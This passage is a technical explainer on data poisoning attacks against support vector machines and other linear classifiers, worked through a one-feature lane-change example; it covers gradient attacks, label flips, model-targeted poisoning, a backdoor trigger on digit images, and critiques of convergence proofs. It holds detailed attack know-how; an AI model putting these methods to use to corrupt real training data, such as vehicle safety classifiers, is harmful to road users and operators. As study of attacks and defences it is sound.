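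| Where the attacker puts the 0.8 record | Boundary if C is 50 or more | Boundary if C is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (unchanged) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | anywhere from 0.43 to 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

An attacker who knows that *C* is 10 would stop at about 0.65, where the record's dual weight is 9.9, just under the cap, because a larger change would do less damage.

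But *C* caps only the dual weight. In the formula w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, each record contributes its dual weight multiplied by its label and features, so a record with extreme features can still have a large effect on w. With *C* at 10, adding a "no change" record with a lateral speed of 0.9 m/s to the same four clean records moves the boundary from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s. If the added record's speed is 1.5 m/s instead, the boundary moves to between 1.1 and 1.2 m/s, above the speeds of both genuine lane changes, so the classifier misses them. The added record has a dual weight of 10 in both cases.

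One record in five is a large share. With thousands of clean records on each side, a single record at 1.5 m/s would have little effect on the margin.

### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

The search for the most damaging position of a planted point is a bilevel problem, which Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, state in a form that covers most attacks of this kind. For an SVM and one planted point with features xₚ and a fixed label yₚ, it reads:

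maximise over xₚ: Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

subject to: f is the SVM that results from training on the clean data plus (xₚ, yₚ), and xₚ stays within set limits.

The sum runs over validation data, a separate set of correct records that the attacker uses to measure the damage. At one level, training minimises loss on the poisoned data, while at the other, the attacker maximises loss on the validation data.

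Trying every position for a poisoning point is impractical with more than a few features, because each trial requires retraining the model. The attacker's objective can also have many peaks, so climbing to the nearest one doesn't guarantee the best attack.

### The gradient attack

The standard way to climb comes from Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They assume a white-box attacker, which they call generally unrealistic but useful as a worst case. The attack has four steps:

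1. Copy a record from the class under attack and give the copy the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM with this record included.
3. Calculate how the validation loss would change if the planted record moved slightly in each direction.
4. Move it a small fixed distance in the direction of steepest increase, retrain, and repeat until the loss stops rising appreciably.

The third step predicts the effect of retraining without doing it. It starts from the SVM's optimality conditions, which sort the training points into three groups. If the planted point moves very slightly, points outside the margin keep a dual weight of 0, and points inside it or on the wrong side keep a dual weight of *C*. Only the offset *b* and the weights of the points on the margin's edge can change, and they must change in a way that keeps those points on the edge.

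Write Qᵢⱼ for yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), the similarity of two points with a sign for whether their labels agree, and Δ for a small change. The conditions become

Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ Δαⱼ + yᵢ Δb + αₚ ΔQᵢₚ = 0 for every edge point i

Σⱼ yⱼ Δαⱼ = 0

where both sums run over the edge points. There is one unknown Δαⱼ for each edge point, plus Δb, and there are just as many equations. Solving this linear system gives the response of the dual weights and the offset to the move. The attacker then adds up the resulting changes in score over the validation records that have a positive loss.

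The planted point's weight, αₚ, scales the model's whole response to moving that point. This weight normally equals *C*, because the point lies deep on the wrong side of the boundary. If the point moves to the correct side and outside the margin, αₚ falls to zero, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls.

Biggio and colleagues maximise the hinge loss rather than the number of errors because the error count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. On their synthetic data, the hinge loss tracked the error rate well.

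Like the SVM's dual problem, these equations use the features only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ, so the attack also works with kernels. An attacker only has to replace the slope of the product with the slope of the kernel. For the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, this slope is

K(xᵢ, xₚ) · γ · (xᵢ − xₚ)

where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. K is close to zero for distant points, so a planted point mostly affects its own neighbourhood. Earlier methods for non-linear classifiers could place a planted point only in the kernel's abstract feature space, where an attacker has no practical way to submit data. This one produces a point in the original inputs.

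### When a point changes group

The prediction holds only while every point stays in its group. In the one-feature example with *C* at 10, when a "no change" record is planted at 0.9 m/s, the records at 0.2 and 1.0 lie on the margin's edges and have dual weights of 4.4 each. Moving the planted record to 1.0 raises those weights to 5.6, but the boundary stays at 0.6 because the same two records still determine it. When the planted record reaches 1.35, both weights reach the cap of 10. Beyond that speed, the two records no longer have to stay on the edges, and the boundary starts to move.

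An attacker who followed the gradient from 0.9 would see no change in the validation loss and stop, although a position slightly further out ruins the classifier. This rarely happens with data that have many features, because the edge points usually don't fix the boundary completely. Even so, the groups change often enough that Biggio and colleagues take many tiny steps and update the SVM after each one. They leave open how to compute the largest step that leaves the groups unchanged.

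With a linear kernel, the validation error can keep growing as the planted point moves outward, as it does in the one-feature example. Biggio and colleagues therefore limit each of the point's features to a fixed range. In traffic data, physical limits on speed and headway could set these ranges.

### What one planted point did to digit classifiers

The synthetic test used two clouds of points in two dimensions, centred 3 units apart, with 25 training points per class and *C* set to 1. With a linear kernel, the attack moved the planted point to a corner of its box. With an RBF kernel, the point ended at a peak of the hinge loss, which was also where classification error was highest in the area examined. The paper shows these errors as coloured maps and does not give single error rates for before and after the attack.

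Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0, using 100 images of 784 pixels for each pair. In the runs they display, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. During the attack, the foot of the planted 7 straightened until the digit looked more like a 1, and the lower part of the 9 grew rounder, like an 8.

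Each run started with a random, mislabelled image, so the initial error rate shows the effect of an ordinary labelling mistake. Optimising the image raised the error much more. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more planted points and different samples, the error grew steadily with the share of poisoned data. Results varied widely, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets.

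These numbers are more useful for studying how the attack works than for estimating risk on the road. With 784 features and only 100 images, the clean data leave a linear classifier a great deal of freedom, while a lane-change classifier with two features and thousands of records has very little.

Biggio and colleagues also name two practical obstacles for the attacker, who has to control the label of the planted point and find real-world data that produce the desired features. Finding such data is fairly easy for lateral speed, which is calculated from consecutive positions. But a single false position distorts two consecutive speeds, one upwards and the next downwards, so an attacker who wants only one of these errors has to falsify the following positions too.

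### How bad could the worst attack be?

A gradient attack finds a damaging point but doesn't prove that it is the most damaging one. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) addresses this problem for logistic regression, a close relative of the SVM that also draws a linear boundary but has a smooth loss. With a penalty on the weights, its training problem has exactly one solution, where the gradient of the training objective is zero. The paper replaces the inner training problem with this zero-gradient equation, which reduces the two-level attack problem to a single level without approximation.

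The resulting problem is still hard to solve because it contains products of the attacker's features and the classifier's weights. Costa and colleagues rearrange the problem so that these products are the only difficult part, then use a general solver to compute an upper limit on the damage. Across eight datasets, their version gave much tighter limits than a direct formulation in the same time. It was still difficult to prove that an attack was the worst possible, so published attacks on linear classifiers are best read as lower limits on the possible damage.

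### Label flips

An attacker who can change labels doesn't need to alter the features. Flipping the label of the record at 1.0 m/s from "change" to "no change" leaves one lane change at 0.8, with "no change" records on both sides of it. No single threshold can separate the two classes, and for any value of *C* the best SVM has w = 0 and b = −1, so it predicts "no change" for every vehicle. If the label had stayed correct, the attacker could have moved the same record to 0.9 or deleted it without any effect, because correctly labeled points outside the margin don't influence the SVM.

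Two early papers studied such attacks on SVMs. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is a preliminary study with rule-of-thumb strategies for choosing labels to flip and a kernel correction meant to make training more tolerant of label errors. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treats the choice of flips as a bilevel problem. Each training label has a variable that is 1 if the attacker flips it and 0 otherwise, and the total cost of the flips must stay within a budget.

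Choosing which labels to flip is hard because there are so many combinations, more than 7 × 10³⁰ for 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues abandoned an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. They instead used an algorithm to search for flipped labels that fit the original classifier badly but the poisoned one well. It alternates between two easier problems, fitting the classifier with the flips fixed and choosing better flips with the classifier fixed. It usually converged within 5 to 10 rounds and took about three seconds for 300 records.

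They compared this attack with flipping the labels of random points, the points nearest the boundary, and those furthest from it. On synthetic data with 100 training points, 20 flips chosen by the attack raised the error of an RBF-kernel SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error. Flipping the nearest points was the least effective strategy, since a soft-margin SVM allows for some errors near the boundary.

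Xiao and colleagues measured how many labels an attacker must flip to raise an SVM's error rate to 50%, the same as guessing, on ten real datasets. With 100 training points, their attack had to flip between 1.4% and 23.7% of the labels for RBF kernels and between 17.1% and 47.8% for linear ones. On several datasets, simply flipping the furthest points did slightly better than the attack against a linear SVM. The share of labels that had to be flipped for a linear SVM stayed roughly constant as the training set grew, so ten times as many records would require about ten times as many flips. The 2011 correction helped against random label errors but not much against labels flipped by an attacker.

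Random flips also did limited harm in more recent measurements. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained a linear SVM on 8,000 MNIST images of all ten digits. Randomly flipping 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels lowered its accuracy by 2.8, 3.6 and 5.0 percentage points, respectively, from a baseline of 84.0%. On pictures of clothing, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, never lost more than one point.

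*LFD-IDS* (Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli, 2025) tests a less subtle attack on an intrusion detector for connected vehicles. The detector is a small neural network that runs in the cloud and classifies tyre temperature, tyre pressure and location readings as normal or malicious. The attack flips 30%, 40% or 50% of the labels at random in resampled versions of the training data. In the more damaging of its two variants, test accuracy fell from 99.96% to 67% with 30% of the labels flipped and to 51% with half flipped.

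The last figure is almost inevitable, because flipping half the labels at random in a two-class problem leaves them with no information about the class. The paper assumes that an attacker can alter only the data of the vehicle they control, so flipping 30% of the labels would require control of vehicles that supply at least 30% of the fleet's data. The study confirms that bad labels can ruin a vehicle security system, but it provides little evidence about an attacker with one car, or about SVMs.

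### Altering features, flipping labels or adding records

The three kinds of poisoning need different access and leave different traces in traffic data.

| Change | Access needed | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering features | A device that reports positions, or the stored records | Positions that jump, or that disagree with another sensor |
| Flipping labels | The stored labels, or the lane numbers behind them | A label that contradicts its own trajectory or those of similar vehicles |
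| Adding records | An account or device that can submit data | Many records from new sources, or features far from the rest |

Adding records is usually the easiest way to poison the training data. Biggio and colleagues observe that attackers can rarely reach an existing training database but can often supply new data. An added record must still receive the wrong label the attacker needs. When labels come from lane numbers, a false trajectory that never crosses a line will be labeled "no change" whatever the attacker wants. The attacker could still submit a trajectory with a high lateral speed and an unchanged lane number, the kind of record that caused the damage in the one-feature example.

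Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, argue that labels are easier to alter than features because label errors are common, especially when labels come from outside sources. This argument is persuasive for hand-labelled data but weaker for lane changes, where software derives the labels from lane numbers. The operator can rerun the software to reveal flipped labels, unless the attacker has also altered the lane numbers.

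How easily an attack is noticed also depends on how much of the model's behaviour it changes. The random flips in Khan and Abusaqer's study showed up in accuracy on clean test images. They also planted a backdoor by stamping a small white square on some training images and relabelling them as zeros. The linear SVM then classified more than 99% of the stamped test images as zeros, while its accuracy on clean digits fell by at most 1.2 points. An operator who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the backdoor. Even obvious attacks show up clearly only on a trustworthy test set, and test records from the same store as the training data may be poisoned too.

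The share of training samples an attacker can poison matters as much as the attack method. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), reports that the literature usually limits this share to less than 30%. One traveller could contribute only a far smaller share than 30% of a large traffic dataset.

### Are SVMs fragile?

The argument that SVMs are fragile starts with their boundary, which depends only on the support vectors. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* describes this dependence as a security risk when an intelligent attacker can manipulate some of the labels. Biggio and colleagues' result with a single planted image seems to confirm the risk.

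Results from larger experiments are more mixed. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the strongest known attacks against undefended linear SVMs on several datasets, adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Dataset | Error before (%) | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
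| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Dogfish (images) | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| Enron (spam email) | 2.9 | 31.9 |

The first row is one of the tasks from 2012. In the 2012 test, one poisoned image among 100 pushed the error to 15% or more, whereas here a 3% share of poisoned images raised it by 2.4 points. Suya and colleagues criticise earlier studies for testing attacks on heavily reduced versions of this task. The tiny training set probably caused much of the fragility in the 2012 result.

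Suya and colleagues trace the datasets' differences in vulnerability to poisoning to three quantities: the separation between the two classes' average scores, the spread of scores within each class, and the size of the permitted region. All three are measured along the direction of the clean classifier's weights. The size of the permitted region is the difference between the highest and lowest scores a poisoned point could have. Linear classifiers resist poisoning when the classes are far apart relative to their spread and the permitted region is small. For digits 6 and 9, the separation was 6.9 times the spread and about a quarter of the permitted size. For Enron, it was 1.2 times the spread and a hundredth of the permitted size.

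They proved this exactly only for a simplified one-dimensional case with bell-shaped classes. For other data they have an upper limit, which for the hinge loss amounts to

error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + size)

where ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Suppose a lane-change classifier has w = 3.33, as in the clean one-feature example, with almost no loss on a large clean dataset. If the permitted lateral speeds span 1.5 m/s, the size is 5, and 1% of poison can add at most about 6 percentage points of error, leaving aside the penalty on the weights. If they span 3 m/s, the limit is 11 points. Physical bounds on the data therefore do help against this kind of attack, even though they can't stop it.

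Good accuracy on clean data is little indication of resistance to poisoning. When Suya and colleagues removed the Enron emails closest to the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised it by 33 percentage points. The census classifier got more than a fifth of clean examples wrong, yet poisoning hardly increased its error. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the three quantities and the damage is so far mainly a correlation.

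If a dataset is vulnerable, an attacker may not need a gradient attack. Cinà and colleagues tested a simpler attack that places poisoned points where the opposite class is densest, without retraining the model. The attacker needs a sample of similar data, but not the actual training set or the model's parameters. On pairs of MNIST digits, this method did about as much damage to a linear SVM as the gradient attack, and sometimes more. It generated 100 points in about 11 seconds, while the gradient attack took at least 123. A larger *C* made the classifiers easier to poison with either method.

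This weakens the objection that poisoning requires knowledge an attacker is unlikely to have, at least when the attacker just wants to make the model worse. But in the time comparison, poison made up 20% of the training data. An attacker who controls only a few records, or who wants a specific boundary, has more reason to calculate each change carefully.

A classifier that is robust on average can still be vulnerable on individual cases. Gupta and colleagues looked for the smallest number of training labels that would have to be flipped for a linear classifier to put a chosen test point in the opposite class. They proved that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on all large datasets, so they calculated upper and lower limits for 15 datasets. The average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to 31% for loan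 applications. For one image of a 0, flipping two labels out of more than a thousand was enough for some linear classifier to fit the altered data and classify the image as a 4.

But training may not produce such a classifier, even when one exists. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and retrained, the digit classifiers gave the desired answer only 17% of the time. In the five datasets that seemed to need the fewest flips (about 4% of the labels or less), the success rate was between 17% and 55%. It was above 90% in most of the datasets that needed more.

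## How training can be steered towards a chosen boundary

An attacker who wants one particular boundary must alter the data so that the chosen classifier has a lower objective value than every other. Fitting the altered data is not enough, because training returns the classifier with the lowest objective value overall. That is why retraining often failed to produce the classifier that Gupta and colleagues wanted from their label flips.

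In model-targeted poisoning, the attacker first chooses a target model and then searches for training data that will produce it or a model very close to it. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, argue that separating these steps makes attacks easier to design, because the search works the same way whether the target misclassifies one group of people or a tenth of all cases. They choose targets using a rule of thumb from earlier work and do not try to find the best one for a given aim.

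### Which targets an attacker can reach

A target for a linear SVM consists of the weights and the offset, so it fixes the width of the margin as well as the position of the boundary. In the one-feature example with *C* at 10, an attacker who can move only the lane-change record at 0.8 m/s can lower the boundary to 0.425 m/s by moving that record to 0.65 m/s, but this narrows the margin from 0.6 to 0.45 m/s. To get the same boundary with the original margin, the attacker has to lower the records at 0.2 and 0.8 m/s by 0.075 m/s each, which puts the margin's edges at 0.125 and 0.725 m/s.

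A target is attainable if some permitted training data lead to it. The two papers with "provable convergence" in their titles define permitted data differently. Suya and colleagues allow any training set made of valid inputs, even one that barely resembles the clean data. Wang and colleagues require the altered data to stay within the perturbation budget and the physical limits, so fewer targets are attainable under their definition. In both papers, attainability means only that suitable data exist, and the attacker still has to find them.

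### Adding the record with the largest loss difference

Suya and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can add records but cannot alter or delete existing ones. The added records may have any valid features and any label. The attack repeats four steps:

1. Train the model on the clean data and the records planted so far.
2. Among all permitted records, find the one on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
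3. Add that record to the training data.
4. Stop if the largest difference is below a chosen threshold, the budget has run out or the model's accuracy is where the attacker wants it. Otherwise, start again.

Each planted record raises the current model's loss relative to the target model's. When no possible record has a large difference in loss between the two models, they behave almost identically on every input.

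The clean one-feature classifier has w = 3.33 and b = −1.67. In this example, the target has w = 2.5 and b = −1.5, which puts its boundary at 0.6 m/s, and lateral speeds from 0 to 1.5 m/s are permitted. For a "no change" record with speed *s* of at least 0.2 m/s, the clean classifier's loss is 3.33s − 0.67 and the target's is 2.5s − 0.5. The difference, 0.83s − 0.17, grows with speed and reaches 1.08 at 1.5 m/s. For a "change" record, the difference never exceeds 0.17. The attack therefore plants a "no change" record at 1.5 m/s.

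With only four clean records and *C* at 10, this first step overshoots badly. As the previous section showed, such a record moves the boundary to between 1.1 and 1.2 m/s, whereas a single record at 0.9 m/s would have produced the target exactly. In a large dataset, one record moves the model only slightly, so overshooting matters less.

The example also shows why the method tends to choose extreme records. The hinge loss keeps growing linearly beyond the margin, so the difference in loss between two models is often largest at the edge of the permitted range. In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues compared this loss-difference attack with their own, which they adapted to add records, on the classifier that distinguishes trucks from cars. The loss-difference attack reached the target with four added records, which looked very different from the clean data. Their own attack needed nine, but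 these lay close to the clean data.

### What the loss-difference theorem guarantees

Suya and colleagues measure the distance between models by their largest loss difference, which depends on the direction of comparison. In the example, the distance is 1.08 from the clean model to the target but only 0.5 from the target to the clean model, where the largest difference comes from a "change" record at 0.8 m/s. For the hinge loss, they prove that a small distance in one direction implies a small distance in the other and similar parameters.

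Their theorem limits the distance ε that remains after *T* planted records:

ε = (regret after T rounds + extra cost of the target on the clean data) / (γT)

γ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the task. The extra loss is the target's loss on the clean data minus the clean model's loss on the same data, so a target that fits the clean data fairly well has a smaller limit. The version proved in the appendix also includes the difference in the weight penalty, which the main text leaves out.

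Regret is a measure from online learning, the study of models that are updated as data arrive. It is the total loss of a sequence of models, each trained only on earlier records, minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. At each step, this attack adds the record on which the latest model does worst relative to the target. If the models kept doing much worse than the target, regret would grow in proportion to *T*. Under suitable conditions it grows only like log *T*, so the average difference in loss between the models and the target shrinks towards zero.

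Because the proof bounds an average, it guarantees that at least one of the first *T* models, though not necessarily the last, is close to the target. This hardly hinders the attacker, who calculates the distance in every round and can stop at the best model.

The logarithmic limit requires either the penalty or the loss to curve upward in every parameter. Suya and colleagues give the SVM penalty as ½‖θ‖², where θ stands for all the parameters. The standard SVM penalises the weights but not the offset *b*, so the result strictly covers only a version that has no offset or penalises it.

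The theorem also gives no useful upper limit on the number of planted records. A second theorem gives a minimum. If the target model has a higher loss on the clean data than some other model, the planted records have to make up the difference, and each can contribute only a limited amount.

Suppose the one-feature dataset contains 100 copies of each of its four records, with *C* still at 10. The clean model's training objective is 5.6. The target model has a loss of 0.5 on each of the 100 lane changes at 0.8 m/s, so its objective is 503.1. Each planted record can close at most 10 × 1.08 = 10.8 of the 497.5 gap, so the attacker needs at least 46 records. Planting 46 "no change" records at 1.5 m/s is also enough to produce the target exactly. If the permitted range extended to 3 m/s, 22 records at that speed would be enough. Moving the boundary by 0.1 m/s therefore takes planted records equal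 to 11.5% of the clean data when the limit is 1.5 m/s, and 5.5% when it is 3 m/s.

The experiments by Suya and colleagues needed similarly large numbers in two of their three datasets.

| Linear SVM and target | Clean records | Planted records | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data, one low-income group classified as high-income | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| Digits 1 and 7, 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 |
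| Digits 1 and 7, 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish images, 10% error | 1,800 | 32 | 15 |

The minimum applies to the model the attack produced, which was close to the target but not identical. In the census test, accuracy on the chosen group fell from 100% to 0.5%. An earlier model-targeted attack with the same number of planted records reduced it to 15.4%. The gap between 1,667 and 1,866 is narrow, so no attack could have produced that census model with many fewer planted records. In other cases, a more efficient attack may be possible.

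For lane changes, an attacker's ability to choose any label is a strong assumption. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who only makes small changes to the features of existing records.

### Why a constraint can remove the derivative

To nudge records efficiently, an attacker needs to know how fast the trained model changes as the data change. Write *x* for the whole training dataset and θ(x) for the model that training produces from it. If training minimises a smooth function without constraints, its gradient is zero at the solution. After a small change in the data, the solution has to move just enough to make the gradient zero again. This gives

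change in θ = −H⁻¹ M × (change in x)

where *H* describes how the training objective curves as the model changes, and *M* describes how a change in the data shifts the objective's gradient. The response is linear, so reversing the change in the data reverses the change in the model.

Inequality constraints can break this rule. In an example from Wang and colleagues, *x* is a single number and training returns the smallest θ that satisfies θ ≥ x and θ ≥ −x, which is θ = |x|. At x = 0, θ rises at a rate of 1 whether *x* increases or decreases, so the ordinary derivative does not exist there.

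In their example, the attacker starts from x = 0 and wants to make x + 2θ as large as possible. Moving right increases it at a rate of 3 and moving left increases it at a rate of 1, so the attacker should move right. These one-sided rates are all the attacker needs to choose a direction.

An SVM can have the same kind of kink. Suppose the one-feature dataset has two lane changes at 0.8 m/s and none at 1.0. Lowering one of them by a small amount lowers the boundary by half as much, because that record becomes the closest to the other class. Raising one of them doesn't move the boundary, because the other is still at the edge of the margin.

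Such kinks are special cases, though. At x = 0.3 in the first example, only the constraint θ ≥ x matters, and the slope is 1. The derivative does not exist only where a constraint starts or stops affecting the solution. In an SVM, this happens when a record lies exactly on the margin's edge and its dual weight is exactly 0 or *C*. Wang and colleagues (2024) describe such records as rare in real data. If there are none and the uniqueness conditions discussed below hold, the SVM solution has an ordinary derivative despite its constraints.

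The gradient formula tested in their comparisons accounts only for how moving a record changes that record's contribution to the weights. Moving a record on the margin's edge also moves the edge, and their own calculation includes this effect. Some of their method's advantage over gradient attacks on SVMs therefore probably comes from a more complete derivative and has little to do with kinks.

### How the semi-derivative method works

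The method relies on two properties of the trained model. It is Lipschitz continuous if it never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the data:

‖θ(x′) − θ(x)‖ ≤ K ‖x′ − x‖

This allows kinks but rules out jumps. For θ = |x|, the constant *K* is 1. The semi-derivative is the rate of change in one chosen direction Δx:

Dθ(x)(Δx) = the limit of [θ(x + tΔx) − θ(x)] / t as t falls to zero from above

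Lipschitz continuity does not guarantee that this limit exists, because a function can oscillate faster and faster near a point without becoming steep. Wang and colleagues use a theorem from a textbook by Dontchev and Rockafellar, which guarantees both Lipschitz continuity and the existence of the limit under two conditions on the constraints and the curvature.

The theorem also shows how to calculate the semi-derivative. It replaces the training problem near its current solution with an auxiliary problem that has a quadratic objective and straight-line constraints. The constraints fall into three groups:

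- Constraints with room to spare drop out, because a tiny change in the data cannot make them matter.
- Constraints that hold exactly and are restraining the solution become equations.
- Constraints that hold exactly but exert no pressure remain inequalities, because the solution may move away from them on one side only.

For a small case, suppose training estimates one number by minimising ½(θ − x)² subject to θ ≥ 0, a simplified version of the bound on the queue model's slope. The solution is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 0, the constraint holds exactly but exerts no pressure, since θ would be 0 without it. The auxiliary problem is to

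minimise ½(Δθ)² − Δx·Δθ subject to Δθ ≥ 0

and its answer is Δθ = Δx for a change to the right and Δθ = 0 for a change to the left. A quadratic problem this simple has replaced the question of how the whole training procedure would respond. For an SVM, the auxiliary problem usually reduces to a set of linear equations for the changes in the weights, the offset and the dual weights of the records on the margin's edge.

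The attacker's objective is the squared distance to the target θ*:

G(x) = ‖θ(x) − θ*‖²

By the chain rule, the semi-derivative of *G* is 2(θ(x) − θ*)·Dθ(x)(Δx). A negative value means that the change Δx brings the model closer to the target. As in the attack on queue estimates, the attacker repeatedly picks the most influential record, moves it slightly in the direction that reduces *G* fastest, and retrains the model. To find that record, Wang and colleagues try a small random change to each record and calculate its effect from the semi-derivative, without retraining. The attack ends when the improvement becomes very small or a limit on the data is violated.

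As with the gradient attack, the prediction holds only near the current data, so the attacker has to rebuild the auxiliary problem from the retrained model after each step.

### Does the method reach every attainable target?

According to the abstract of the paper by Wang and colleagues, the method converges to any attainable target under certain conditions. The convergence theorem puts a figure on its speed. If x̄ is the clean data, xₖ the data after *k* steps and x* data that produce the target, then

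G(xₖ) − G(x*) ≤ (1 − σ/L)ᵏ (G(x̄) − G(x*))

The theorem's main statement mistakenly reverses the differences, but the proof in the appendix derives this version. If σ/L is 0.1, for example, the squared distance falls below a tenth of its original value within 22 steps.

The number *L* limits how sharply *G* can curve, and σ is the least it must curve. If σ is positive, *G* is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction at least as much as a certain parabola and so has a single lowest point. The theorem needs *G* to be strongly convex in the data. Using a squared distance is not enough to satisfy this assumption, contrary to what Wang and colleagues state, because squared distance is strongly convex in the model, and the training procedure that produces the model from the data can destroy that property.

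The paper's own example shows that the objective can be non-convex. If training returns |x| and the target is 1, the objective is (|x| − 1)², which is 0 at x = 1 and x = −1 but 1 at their midpoint, x = 0. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

For SVMs, the strong convexity assumption fails for a more basic reason. *G* stays constant while the attacker moves a record around outside the margin on its own side of the boundary, and a strongly convex function can't stay constant in any direction. Nearly every useful SVM has such records, so many different datasets produce exactly the same model.

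This breaks the proof, but the method may still work. The proof uses strong convexity mainly to show that whenever the model is far from the target, some permitted direction leads downhill steeply enough. The function (|x| − 1)² has this weaker property wherever *x* can move freely. With *L* = 2, the stated step takes the attacker from *x* = 0.1 to *x* = 1.

Limits on the data can remove even the weaker property. Suppose *x* has to stay between −0.5 and 1, and the clean value is −0.2. The target is attainable because *x* = 1 produces it exactly. But the downhill direction from −0.2 is to the left, and the stated step leads to −1, which is outside the permitted range. An attacker who stops at −0.5 is stuck with a learned value of 0.5, since any permitted move from there at first increases the distance to the target. This example shows that one record and one limit are enough to prevent convergence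 to an attainable target.

When the attacker changes two or more numbers, a step can leave the permitted region even if *G* is strongly convex. Optimisers usually correct this by moving to the nearest permitted point after each step. The theorem's step does not include this correction, and the published algorithm stops when it violates a limit.

The convergence theorem also excludes cases with kinks, because the slope changes abruptly at a kink and no finite *L* can bound the curvature there. Wang and colleagues introduced semi-derivatives to handle these cases.

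Finally, each step in the theorem moves the entire dataset in the best direction, while the algorithm moves one record at a time. This restriction mostly slows the attack if the objective is smooth, but it can stop the attack altogether at a kink. For example, an attacker might control only the two lane changes at 0.8 m/s in the earlier dataset and want the boundary at 0.55, with the margin's edges at 0.2 and 0.9. Moving both records to 0.9 achieves this. Raising only one has no effect, and lowering one moves the result further from the target, so an attacker who considers one record at a time finds no improvement and stops before changing anything.

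In the 2024 study, moving three records per round reached the target much faster than moving one. The test measured speed, but it suggests that moving several records at once is practical.

### When an SVM meets the conditions

The single-step calculation is better justified because it relies on a sound textbook theorem. An attacker still has to check that the theorem's two conditions hold for the particular SVM and data.

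The first condition requires the constraints that hold with equality to be linearly independent. For a linear SVM, each record on the margin's edge contributes a list containing its features and a 1, all multiplied by its label, and these lists must be linearly independent. With lateral speed and headway as features, each list has three entries, so at most three lists can be independent, and the condition fails if four or more records lie on the edge. It also fails if two records on the edge are identical, which can happen when a car drives steadily and its position is recorded ten times a second.

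Wang and colleagues checked this condition numerically for the truck classifier in 2024 and found that it held. A check on the clean data does not show that the condition holds throughout the attack, because each step changes the records and may change which of them are on the edge.

The semi-derivative can exist even when the condition fails. The dataset with twin records at 0.8 m/s fails the condition because it has three records on the edge and only one feature, yet its one-sided rates are easy to calculate. The paper's own illustration of a semi-derivative, θ = |x|, also fails the condition at x = 0, where two constraints hold exactly and there is only one number to learn. The theorem that is supposed to supply the semi-derivative therefore does not cover this example.

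The second condition concerns curvature. The SVM's training objective curves upward when the weights change, but not when only the offset *b* changes. This does not matter if at least one record lies on the margin's edge with a dual weight strictly between 0 and *C*, because such a record fixes *b*. Otherwise, the condition fails.

If no record lies on the edge, *b* can shift slightly without changing the total loss. *Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020) uses this fact in one of its proofs. This happened in the one-feature example, where any boundary from 0.47 to 0.53 m/s was equally good when *C* was 5. *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, by Burges and Crisp, gives a simpler example with two records, one of each class, at −1 and +1. If *C* is 0.25, the weight is 0.5 and any *b* from −0.5 to 0.5 is optimal, so the boundary can lie anywhere between the two records. When a range of boundaries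 is equally good, a tiny change in the data can make the boundary jump.

Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that the curvature condition always holds for SVMs, but they assume that at least one record on the edge has an intermediate dual weight. They also report that the gradient attack stopped early because no such records remained. The same could in principle happen during the semi-derivative attack, and the theorem would then no longer support its formula.

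Burges and Crisp prove that all optimal solutions share the same weights even when *b* varies, and they expect non-unique solutions to be the exception. The lane-change attack aims only to make the two weights equal, so an undetermined *b* does not affect that goal, but it would be a serious problem for an attacker who wants the boundary at a particular lateral speed.

Equal weights are also an unusual target because infinitely many models have them, while the convergence theorem assumes a single target model θ*.

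### Proof and observation

For SVMs, Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough step in a permitted direction brings the model closer to the target if both conditions hold for the current data and the semi-derivative is negative in that direction. They do not prove that repeated steps will reach the target, or show how many steps that would take. The attack did reach equal weights in the lane-change simulation, but that result covers only one dataset and one target.

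The loss-difference attack has the stronger guarantee, at least for models with a suitable penalty on every parameter, but it assumes the attacker can add as many records as needed and label them freely. Neither theorem shows that someone who controls a few vehicles can produce a chosen boundary.

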